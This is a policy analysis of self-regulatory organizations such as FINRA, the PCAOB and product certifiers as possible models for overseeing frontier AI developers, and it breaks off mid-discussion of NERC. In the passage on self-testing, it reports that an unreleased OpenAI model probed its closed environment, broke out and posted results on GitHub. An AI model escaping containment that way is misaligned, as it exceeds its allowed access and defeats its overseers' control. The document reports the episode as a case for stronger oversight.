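# Government-supervised self-regulatory organizations as templates for AI oversight

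## What it means for a private body to regulate under government supervision

Private organizations administer many of the rules that bind American and European businesses. A US stockbroker answers first to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation that brokerage firms fund. A hospital that wants to treat Medicare patients is usually inspected by the Joint Commission, another nonprofit. A company that sells pacemakers in Europe needs a certificate from a testing organization that it hires. A government agency grants each of these bodies its authority, checks its work and can take that authority away.

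In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body patterned on FINRA to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that even rivals such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called the plan thoughtful. Whether such a body would work depends a good deal on which existing one it is modeled on, because "self-regulation" covers several quite different arrangements.

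A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run at least partly by an industry, that writes and enforces binding rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. Without that supervision, it would be roughly a trade association that sets rules for its members. "Certifier" is a broader term for any private body that decides whether a firm or product meets a standard. The supervisor is the government agency that authorizes an SRO or certifier, checks its work and can overrule or remove it.

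### Three arrangements that share a name

FINRA is an industry body that writes rules of conduct for its member brokerage firms, examines them and punishes those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA's board includes both people from the industry and public governors, who have no material business tie to it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) also lists self-regulatory organizations (SROs) under other agencies: the CME Group, which runs futures exchanges under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and a horse-racing authority under the Federal Trade Commission. Kahn's claim that only the SEC has an express mandate in statute to hand powers to SROs and oversee them therefore seems too narrow, and Congress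 could put an AI body under a different agency.

Underwriters Laboratories, the Joint Commission and Europe's notified bodies are outside testers and accreditors, with no members to govern. They examine a product or an organization against a standard, then give or withhold approval. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, recognizes Underwriters Laboratories and several competitors to test equipment for US workplaces. The Joint Commission grants accreditation, a formal finding that an organization, such as a hospital or a laboratory, is fit to do its work. A hospital accredited by an approved private body can receive deemed status, which means it legally counts as meeting the government's own conditions for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. A notified body is a private or public organization that an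 EU member state has designated to assess products before manufacturers may sell them.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the private accounting firms that companies on US stock exchanges hire to audit their books. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, to replace the profession's supervision of itself. The GW Regulatory Studies Center classes it as both an SRO and an informal federal agency. It is closer to a public inspector of private auditors than to an SRO, since the SEC appoints the board and no practicing auditor sits on it.

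People who argue about AI often mix these arrangements together. The body that Hassabis has in mind would set standards, as FINRA does, but it would also test models. FINRA does not test products, so that part of the job is closer to what Underwriters Laboratories does. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, responded by asking for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards, which adds the accounting model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that everyone at the frontier of AI now agrees on testing by third parties, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. That agreement leaves open which kind of third party would do the testing, since a stockbrokers' association, a product laboratory and an accounting firm would all qualify.

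Compared on six points, the five bodies look like this:

| | FINRA | Underwriters Laboratories | Joint Commission | EU notified bodies | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes it | SEC | OSHA | Medicare agency | An EU member state | Congress, through the SEC |
| Must firms use it? | Yes, to deal with the public | Many workplace products need some recognized laboratory | No; state inspection is the alternative | Yes, for many higher-risk products | Yes, to audit listed companies |
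| Can they choose a rival? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, across the EU | No |
| Who pays | Member firms | Manufacturers | Hospitals | Manufacturers | Mostly listed companies |
| Who checks it | SEC | OSHA | Medicare agency | National authorities | SEC |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion from the industry | Loss of its safety mark | Loss of accreditation | Loss of certificate | Ban on auditing listed companies |

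FINRA and the PCAOB are the only two of the five bodies without competitors, and the only two that can bar a firm from its line of business. A certifier with competitors can do little more than withdraw its own approval, and the firm may then try another certifier or, if it is a hospital, ask for a state inspection. Industry funds all five bodies, but the PCAOB gets most of its money from auditors' clients and very little from the auditors it inspects.

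### Why governments use private bodies, and what they risk

The usual argument for these bodies starts with expertise. People who know how a brokerage hides losses or how a circuit breaker fails mostly work in the industry, and a private body can hire them at salaries above the civil-service scale. Staffing a government office can be harder. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Before that, Kahn reports, the administration had replaced its original choice for the post because of past work for Anthropic. An SRO would probably consider that experience a qualification.

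A second reason to use a private body is that industry fees can fund it without taxpayer money or a yearly vote in Congress. Kahn expects this part of the Hassabis plan to please the White House. Private bodies can also revise a technical standard faster than an agency can usually change a regulation, although they lose some of that speed if a supervisor has to approve every new rule.

Closeness to the industry can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Capture can take the form of leniency. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticized FINRA for acting more in the interest of the brokerages that fund it than of investors. Capture can also produce strict rules that only incumbents can afford to follow. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification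 process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Loosening the rules would reduce the burden on smaller developers but make the leniency worse, so a designer cannot fix both problems just by making the rules stricter or looser.

Firms that can choose among certifiers may go certifier shopping, picking the one they expect to be most lenient. A laboratory that fails too many products may lose clients to one that fails fewer, which creates pressure to be lenient even without corrupt intent. Supervisors have partial remedies. Medicare, for example, tests accreditors through validation surveys, in which the government re-inspects a hospital that an accreditor has just passed.

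Another concern is power without accountability. The GW Regulatory Studies Center recounts the case of Frank Black, a brokerage owner against whom FINRA sought a $243,000 fine and a lifetime industry ban over records of office visits. FINRA's hearing officers took up the case in 2015. Ten years later, after an appeal within FINRA and another to the SEC, it was before a federal appeals court. Voters had no say over the people who brought the charges, and the layers of review that protect a defendant also lengthened the wait. US courts set an outer limit on such power through the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that private parties may not wield government power unless a public agency stays in control.

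### Who tests frontier models today

Only a few companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that President Trump secured on September 29, 2026. Nvidia signed although it is chiefly a chipmaker. No Chinese developer signed, although Kahn describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, as almost equal to the top American models.

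AI developers do most of the testing of their own models. Their staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and each company decides what to publish, usually in a report called a system card. Self-testing can find serious problems. In July OpenAI described an unreleased model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its closed environment, then broke out and posted its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. It said its existing evaluations had not captured risks of this kind. Outsiders know about the episode because OpenAI chose to describe it.

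Developers also admit outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, on terms the two sides negotiate. The September accord would give outsiders a regular role. Its signatories agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the other three. No law requires any of this. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

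On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" for a meeting of the board committee by the same January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditor's job is also a little unclear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls work, but in the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is "to monitor model safety", a much larger task. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government task force that agreed to the dates. He knows the older models well because he supervised both FINRA and the PCAOB as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

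The accord also has no rule about who may serve as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements. The objection still looks right, and Mascellino's summary of the two-page document contains no such definitions either. Developers will hire auditors, much as listed companies do, but no body like the PCAOB will oversee those auditors.

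Government institutes do the rest of the testing. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements date from May 5, 2026, and cover tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do.

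Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the security agencies a larger role. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models pass the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to select those partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology could fall outside it.

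Outsiders can see very little of how this works in practice. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in early August that only participating companies would get the details of the voluntary framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order.

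Participation has also been uneven. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) describes how, in late June, the White House was still pressing Meta to join a review program to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models. Reports in September said that the UK's AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, would not get access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. Washington did not rely only on voluntary measures, however. Twice that summer it stepped in to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in what Axios called improvised regulation.

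### Three views of what AI should borrow

The present system therefore has testers but no SRO or certifier, because no private body writes rules that bind developers and no tester's verdict decides whether a model may be sold. People who want to change this fall into three camps. The first, whose best-known advocate is Hassabis, wants a single industry-funded body modeled on FINRA, federally supervised and eventually mandatory for every frontier developer. The second wants the government to license several competing private certifiers and let developers choose among them. The third, which includes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wants a public regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that itself decides whether to block a model's release.

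## How FINRA governs stockbrokers under the SEC

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and put it in charge of the stock exchanges. But thousands of brokers traded "over the counter", by telephone rather than on an exchange, and the SEC did not have the staff to inspect them all. Congress responded with the Maloney Act of 1938, which added section 15A to the Exchange Act. Section 15A lets brokers form an association that polices its own members under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

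### Registration and compulsory membership

Section 15A sets conditions an association must meet before the SEC may register it. The association must be able to enforce the securities laws against its members, and it must give them fair representation in choosing its directors and a fair procedure when it disciplines them. Other conditions are meant to keep a regulator run by competitors from becoming a cartel. The association must admit any registered broker without a disqualifying record, and it may not fix commissions or minimum profits, discriminate unfairly between brokers, or burden competition more than the Act's purposes require. A charter for an AI body run by competing developers would need much the same clauses.

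Joining NASD was at first voluntary, but firms that stayed out lost the usual trade discount, because Section 15A lets an association forbid its members to offer outside brokers better prices than they offer the public. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Under a neighboring section of the U.S. Code, the SEC's registration of a new broker takes effect only when the broker joins a registered association, or an exchange if it trades solely there, though the SEC can grant exemptions. A brokerage that left FINRA would generally have to stop dealing with the public, whereas developers that signed the White House accord can leave it when they like.

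### How a rule takes effect

FINRA often consults its members before it proposes a rule. Once its board has approved a draft, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Section 19 of the Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, gives the SEC its powers from that point on. The SEC must approve a rule it finds consistent with the Act and disapprove one it does not. In principle, then, it cannot reject a lawful rule merely because it would have written a different one.

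The SEC must act on FINRA's proposed rule changes by set deadlines, and if it misses one, the law treats the change as approved. On January 22, 2026, FINRA proposed changes to Rule 5110, which covers the terms on which brokerages underwrite public offerings of shares. The SEC (2026) published the proposal in the Federal Register on January 30. It then had 45 days, until March 16, to approve the proposal, reject it or open formal proceedings, and could extend that deadline by 45 days, to April 30, if it gave reasons. The SEC (2026) issued its release on the filing on April 23, a week before the extended deadline. Formal proceedings give the SEC up to 180 days from publication, in this case until July 29, and a final 60-day extension would have run to September 27.

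Some filings take much longer than others. On March 30, FINRA proposed new rules on who may buy shares in initial public offerings (SEC, 2026). In July, FINRA (2026) told its members that an amended version would stay open for comment and rebuttal into August. By then the first 90 days had passed, so the SEC had presumably opened formal proceedings.

New fees, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also let a rule take effect immediately if investors need the protection. This emergency route would be important in AI, where a new model can change the risks in less time than an ordinary filing takes.

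The SEC may add to, delete from or strike down FINRA's rules on its own initiative if it publishes its reasons and gives interested parties a chance to argue in person. Any text it adds becomes a FINRA rule, which FINRA must enforce.

### How a disciplinary case moves

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 people registered with them. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 risk-based examinations of firms, roughly three for every ten members. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. Most cases that lead to a penalty are settled. In a contested case, FINRA's lawyers file a complaint and a panel decides it. The panel usually consists of one hearing officer on FINRA's staff and two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. A broker who loses there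 can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court of appeals.

John Saad's case went through all of these stages, some of them more than once. In 2006 Saad, a regional director at a brokerage owned by the insurer Penn Mutual, claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken and for a phone he had bought for someone else. The firm fired him and reported his departure to the regulator, as brokerages must, and the regulator investigated. A FINRA panel barred him from the industry for life in 2008, its appeals council agreed, and the SEC upheld the bar in 2010. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back because the SEC had ignored evidence in Saad's favor. FINRA and the SEC barred him again. In 2017 the court told the SEC to consider whether a lifetime bar was a remedy or a punishment, and in 2020 the court let the bar stand. The case ended fourteen years after the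 expense claims, so Frank Black's decade of litigation is not an isolated example.

Saad could not work as a broker in the meantime, because a penalty stays in force during an appeal to the SEC unless the SEC suspends it. The brokerage Alpine Securities has challenged FINRA's power to expel a firm before the SEC reviews the case.

The review also favors brokers, who get several hearings if they think FINRA was too harsh, while customers who think it was too lenient get none. Under section 19, the SEC may cancel or reduce a penalty that it finds excessive or oppressive, but it may not increase one. FINRA has to notify the SEC of final penalties and of refusals to admit or serve someone. It does not have to send notice when it drops an investigation, so nobody can appeal that decision.

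The SEC has other ways to deal with leniency. It can bring its own case against a brokerage, and after a hearing it can expel a firm from FINRA for willful violations. If FINRA fails to enforce the rules and has no reasonable excuse, Section 19 allows the SEC to censure it, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it. The SEC can also remove FINRA's officers and directors.

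The SEC's power to revoke FINRA's registration is probably not a credible threat, and the SEC has never used it against FINRA or NASD. The law requires most brokers to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. If FINRA lost its registration, the SEC would have to exempt about 3,200 firms from the requirement and supervise them itself until a replacement existed. A supervisor with only one SRO cannot easily remove it, and the supervisor of a single AI body would have the same problem.

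Injured customers have even less recourse, because federal courts have given SROs absolute immunity from private damages suits over their regulatory work. An investor whose warning FINRA ignored, for example, cannot collect damages from it. The courts reason that SROs stand in for a government agency that would itself be immune. The Fifth Circuit applied this immunity to NASD's disciplinary work in *Austin Municipal Securities v. NASD* in 1985, and in 2011 the Second Circuit extended it to a member firm's claims that NASD had misled its members about the merger that created FINRA. The immunity does not cover commercial activity, so in *Weissman v. NASD* (2007) the Eleventh Circuit let an investor sue over advertisements that had promoted shares in the telecoms company WorldCom.

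### How often FINRA punishes

FINRA's *Key Statistics* covers 2020 to 2024, and the annual report adds 2025. "Disgorgement" is money an offender must give up because it came from the offense.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
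| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Restitution to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

Over six years, FINRA expelled 20 of more than 3,000 firms and barred nearly 1,300 people, so the heaviest penalty falls mostly on individuals.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases more narrowly than FINRA does, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* reports that a single $26 million fine against the trading app Robinhood kept total fines up; without it, they would have fallen by 15%. The number of fines of $1 million or more dropped from 15 to 10, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

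FINRA's case count may be falling because brokers behave better, because FINRA settles more problems informally, as it says it is trying to do, or because it has cut back enforcement. *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (InvestmentNews, 2026) favors the last explanation, describing "a significant reining-in" of the enforcement program. That seems right for at least part of the drop, since FINRA was also cutting its budget and offering staff a buyout. The same article reports that executives at small brokerages have long complained that FINRA singles them out because they cannot afford to fight back. FINRA has since commissioned an outside review of its enforcement program, and its board received a briefing on the review in June (FINRA, 2026).

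### Where the money comes from and where fines go

FINRA took in $1.66 billion in operating revenue in 2025, after returning $150 million to its members in rebates. Regulatory fees, which depend mainly on a firm's trading, income and headcount, made up 60% of that revenue. Another 23% came from charges for services such as qualification exams and registrations, and 17% from contract work, much of it for stock exchanges. Expenses were $1.72 billion, but investment gains on its reserves left FINRA with net income of $252.8 million. About two-thirds of expenses typically go to staff, who numbered roughly 4,000 before the 2025 buyout.

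FINRA has budgeted about 10% less for operating expenses in 2026 than in 2025. Its *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion. FINRA notes with some pride that its fees are at a 15-year low as a share of its members' revenue. An outsider might worry about this, because the regulator is growing more slowly than the industry it oversees.

Fines raise a different problem. A regulator that lives on fines has a reason to punish too much, and one that returns them to its members makes punishment partly painless for the industry. FINRA keeps fines in a separate account, and its board or finance committee has to approve any use of them. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists four permitted purposes:

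- one-off or capital projects that improve oversight or help firms comply
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's staff
- capital projects that new laws, rules or audits require
- topping up reserves that have fallen too low

In 2025 FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines and spent $84.9 million on these purposes. It covered the difference from its reserves and operating surplus. The largest share went to technology, including $10.4 million for tools that examiners use. FINRA (2026) writes in its budget summary that it "can meet its budget goals without imposing any fines", and staff pay does not depend on them.

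The separation is not quite complete, because FINRA would presumably have bought much of that technology anyway, so each dollar of fines saves a dollar of its reserves. But the fines came to only about 4% of its net revenue, too little to explain much about whom it pursues. An AI body could copy the arrangement fairly easily.

### How power moved to the SEC

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, thought industry should take the lead in regulating itself, while the government kept a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", and hoped never to fire it. The law gave the SEC a similar backup role for almost four decades. NASD's rules took effect unless the SEC objected in time, and the SEC had even less say over the stock exchanges' rules.

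A wave of brokerage failures around 1970 weakened Congress's faith in this approach. In 1975 it replaced section 19 with the version that requires the SEC to approve rules in advance and lets it rewrite them. An amendment note in the U.S. Code gives the purpose as consolidating and expanding the SEC's oversight. Congress loosened this control slightly in 2010, when it added the current deadlines and the default approval of rules the SEC fails to act on.

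The 1975 law did not prevent the worst scandal in NASD's history. NASD owned Nasdaq, an electronic stock market, and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, which examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used quotes that ended in odd eighths (one, three, five or seven). This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. Christie and Schultz could not rule out tacit collusion as the explanation. Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. A follow-up paper with Jeffrey Harris showed that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths on the second day of coverage, and that the gap in those stocks fell by nearly half.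 Such a sudden change is hard to explain without collusion.

On August 8, 1996, the SEC censured NASD for failing to investigate and enforce its rules properly and for letting dealers have undue influence over its regulatory work. NASD accepted 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance, an internal audit office under a committee without an industry majority, and spending an extra $100 million on oversight over five years. The SEC had finally used the power Douglas wanted it to hold in reserve, but only after two academics with public price data had found what NASD, with far better access, had missed or tolerated.

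### The November 2026 governance filing

Thirty years later, FINRA wants to loosen the main safeguard. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that on November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a board on which industry governors outnumber public ones.

The present board has 22 to 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), although the bylaws apparently allow as few as 16. The chief executive holds one seat, industry governors hold ten, and public governors hold the remaining 11 to 14. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive. Industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two, with seven to five on the smallest board and ten to nine on the largest. Industry could also hold majorities on the committees for executive matters, finance, nominations and regulatory policy, while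 the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

FINRA argues that a smaller board would work more efficiently, include a wider range of firms and make better use of industry expertise. Its main response to concerns about NASD's history is that NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, which ended the conflict of interest behind the 1996 order. It adds that professional staff decide whom to charge, that its adjudication is independent and that the SEC still oversees everything it does.

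The point about Nasdaq is a good one, because FINRA no longer profits from a market whose dealers it polices. But the SEC also complained in 1996 that regulated firms were pressuring their regulator, and firms can do that even if the regulator doesn't run a stock exchange. Control of the nominations committee would probably give the industry more say over who represents the public. The argument from expertise is even weaker, because the industry already has ten seats on the board, and one of its executives, Scott Curtis of the brokerage Raymond James, is the chair.

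Bureaucracy Times reports that FINRA cites adjudicatory processes "without member involvement", but FINRA writes in its annual report that representatives of member firms can serve as adjudicators in certain disciplinary cases. The filing may mean only that the firms on the board stay out of individual cases, which would be a much narrower promise.

The statute would not stop the change, because section 15A requires only that "one or more" directors represent investors and companies that issue securities and have no ties to a brokerage. The public majority comes from the 1996 order and FINRA's bylaws, and the SEC can relax both. An AI statute that copied section 15A would therefore not guarantee a public majority unless Congress added that requirement.

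The SEC published notice of the proposal on November 10. It cannot approve the change before about December 10 unless it finds good cause to act sooner. Its first deadline falls around December 25, and if it uses every extension, the process could last until July 2027. If the SEC does not act by its deadline, the rule change is approved automatically, but that probably would not release FINRA from the 1996 undertaking on board composition. FINRA has applied separately for that release.

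### What FINRA has missed

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money until he confessed in December 2008. NASD and then FINRA had examined his brokerage at least every other year since 1989. In February 2009, the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud of about $7 billion, in which a Texas brokerage sold certificates of deposit from Stanford's bank in Antigua.

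A committee appointed by FINRA's board reported on both cases in October 2009. It found that NASD had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority over, but the committee thought examiners had seen facts that deserved more questions. In both cases, the limits of FINRA's jurisdiction gave its staff a reason to stop looking. An AI body with power only over released models could have the same problem with models that a developer uses internally.

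The SEC did no better, even though it had the jurisdiction that FINRA lacked. Its inspector general found that the agency had received detailed complaints about Madoff for years, and that examiners in its Fort Worth office had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. These two cases are therefore poor evidence that a public agency would outperform an SRO. They suggest that a second regulator adds less protection than it seems to, since each can assume that the other is handling the problem.

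Evidence on everyday misconduct is more useful than two famous frauds. FINRA publishes brokers' employment and disciplinary histories in a free database called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used it to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. Misconduct included customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award, regulatory penalties, and firings over alleged wrongdoing. About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some large firms more than 15% did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work at another firm in the industry within a year.

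The study has no comparison group of brokers without an SRO, so we cannot tell from it how much misconduct FINRA prevents. Some firms also settle weak complaints to save on legal fees, which would inflate the 7%. Neither problem explains the repeat offenders. In 2015, FINRA economists Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin had already found that the riskiest fifth of brokers, as predicted from their records, accounted for more than half of the harm to investors. FINRA knew roughly which brokers were most likely to cause harm, but its members kept hiring them. Since 2022, a rule has let FINRA require firms with unusually many past offenders to set cash aside for possible claims.

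BrokerCheck has gaps because a broker can ask an arbitrator to recommend that a customer's complaint be erased, or "expunged". A court then has to confirm the decision. Expungement should remove only complaints that are false, clearly mistaken or about the wrong person. If it worked that way, brokers with expunged records would be no more likely than others to commit new misconduct, but Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that they were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to do so. Customers who had already settled often had no reason to object, so arbitrators heard only the broker's side. Since October 2023 FINRA has set time limits on expungement requests, given state regulators a chance to oppose them and required a unanimous panel of three specially trained arbitrators for most of them.

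## The case for one mandatory body for frontier AI

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) is probably the clearest statement of the view that Congress should make every frontier developer join a single SRO. Mark Thomas was a student at Harvard Law School when the article came out in April. People who want a FINRA for AI generally know about FINRA's failures. Thomas, for example, cites both the odd-eighths scandal and Madoff, and argues that a new body could start from the lessons of those failures.

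The argument starts with competition between labs. A lab that tests its models for longer releases them later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would fund its next model. Thomas's main example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases and said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. Anthropic's explanation is weak evidence, because a company that breaks a promise can easily blame its rivals. But the incentive exists whether or not it explains Anthropic's decision, and labs that agreed among themselves to slow down could face an antitrust suit.

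To judge a model's risks, a regulator needs details of its training data, training methods and safety tests. Much of this is secret, and some of it is known only to the people who did the work. Government pay and hiring rules make those people hard to recruit. Rules also go out of date quickly. Thomas thinks a framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4.

Finally, some harms cannot be undone. A court can award damages only after a disaster, when the developer may be bankrupt, so developers have reason to discount the worst outcomes. Insurance is of limited help. Private nuclear insurers, for example, together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

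Thomas concludes that the rules must bind every developer, apply before release, and be written by people who understand the technology. If every developer has to belong to the body, "no lab would face a competitive disadvantage for investing in safety". The body would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own. It would leave job losses and copyright to others.

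Rivalry and irreversible harm are reasons for binding rules, but a government agency could write those. The case for using an SRO instead depends on knowledge and speed. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same advantages, including industry funding and freedom from civil-service pay. He doubts it would, because a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. He is surely right about salaries that high, but Congress has gone part of the way with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from them, and sets its own pay scale.

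### The July design

Thomas's second article, published on July 30, changes several features of the April plan. Any developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) would have to join. Thomas says only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Because the threshold measures computation rather than capability, a developer with a more efficient method could build a dangerous model and stay below it. Thomas wants the supervisor to replace the threshold with a test of capability and, in the meantime, to be able to designate firms that have clearly organized themselves to avoid the rules.

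In April Thomas wanted a new supervising agency that would leave CAISI unchanged. The July version would build the supervisor from CAISI by moving its model testing out of NIST, the government's standards institute, but keeping it in the Commerce Department. The SEC knows more about overseeing SROs than any other agency, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats. Thomas no longer sees much point in choosing an agency for its independence, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Insulation from politics would have to come from the SRO's own board, which the president cannot fire.

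Much therefore depends on the board. Members would elect the industry governors, whereas in April each firm had its own seat. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each independent candidate, who would then need a majority of the industry governors and a separate majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the result. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

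Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects. This procedure would probably produce them, but it would also let the industry block anyone it fears. If the board became too friendly to member companies, the supervisor could reject new governors but could not remove sitting ones. Thomas also cites the public majority on FINRA's board as a precedent, but FINRA asked to give up that majority about three months later.

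The April plan relied on fees from the labs. In July Thomas replaced them with a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate. The levy would cover foreign models that run on American machines, and no single developer could threaten the budget by withholding its fees. The levy would work less well against Google, which is both a frontier developer and one of the largest sellers of computing power.

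Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. American cloud companies and resellers could offer a closed foreign model only if the SRO had certified the version they sell. Open-weight models need a different approach because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Thomas would have the supervisor test these models at public expense and keep a register of those it has cleared. A company that deployed one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards.

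Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get hold of a foreign model, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. This is a good answer for ordinary harms but a poor one for biological weapons, where the determined individual is the person to worry about.

### The power to demand a rule

Without supervision, an SRO might write only the minimum that its statute requires. Thomas looks at two ways a supervisor can prevent this, one of which comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that writes reliability standards for the power grid. A blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and in 2005 Congress made compliance with such standards compulsory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, can approve a proposed standard or send it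 back, but it cannot write one itself.

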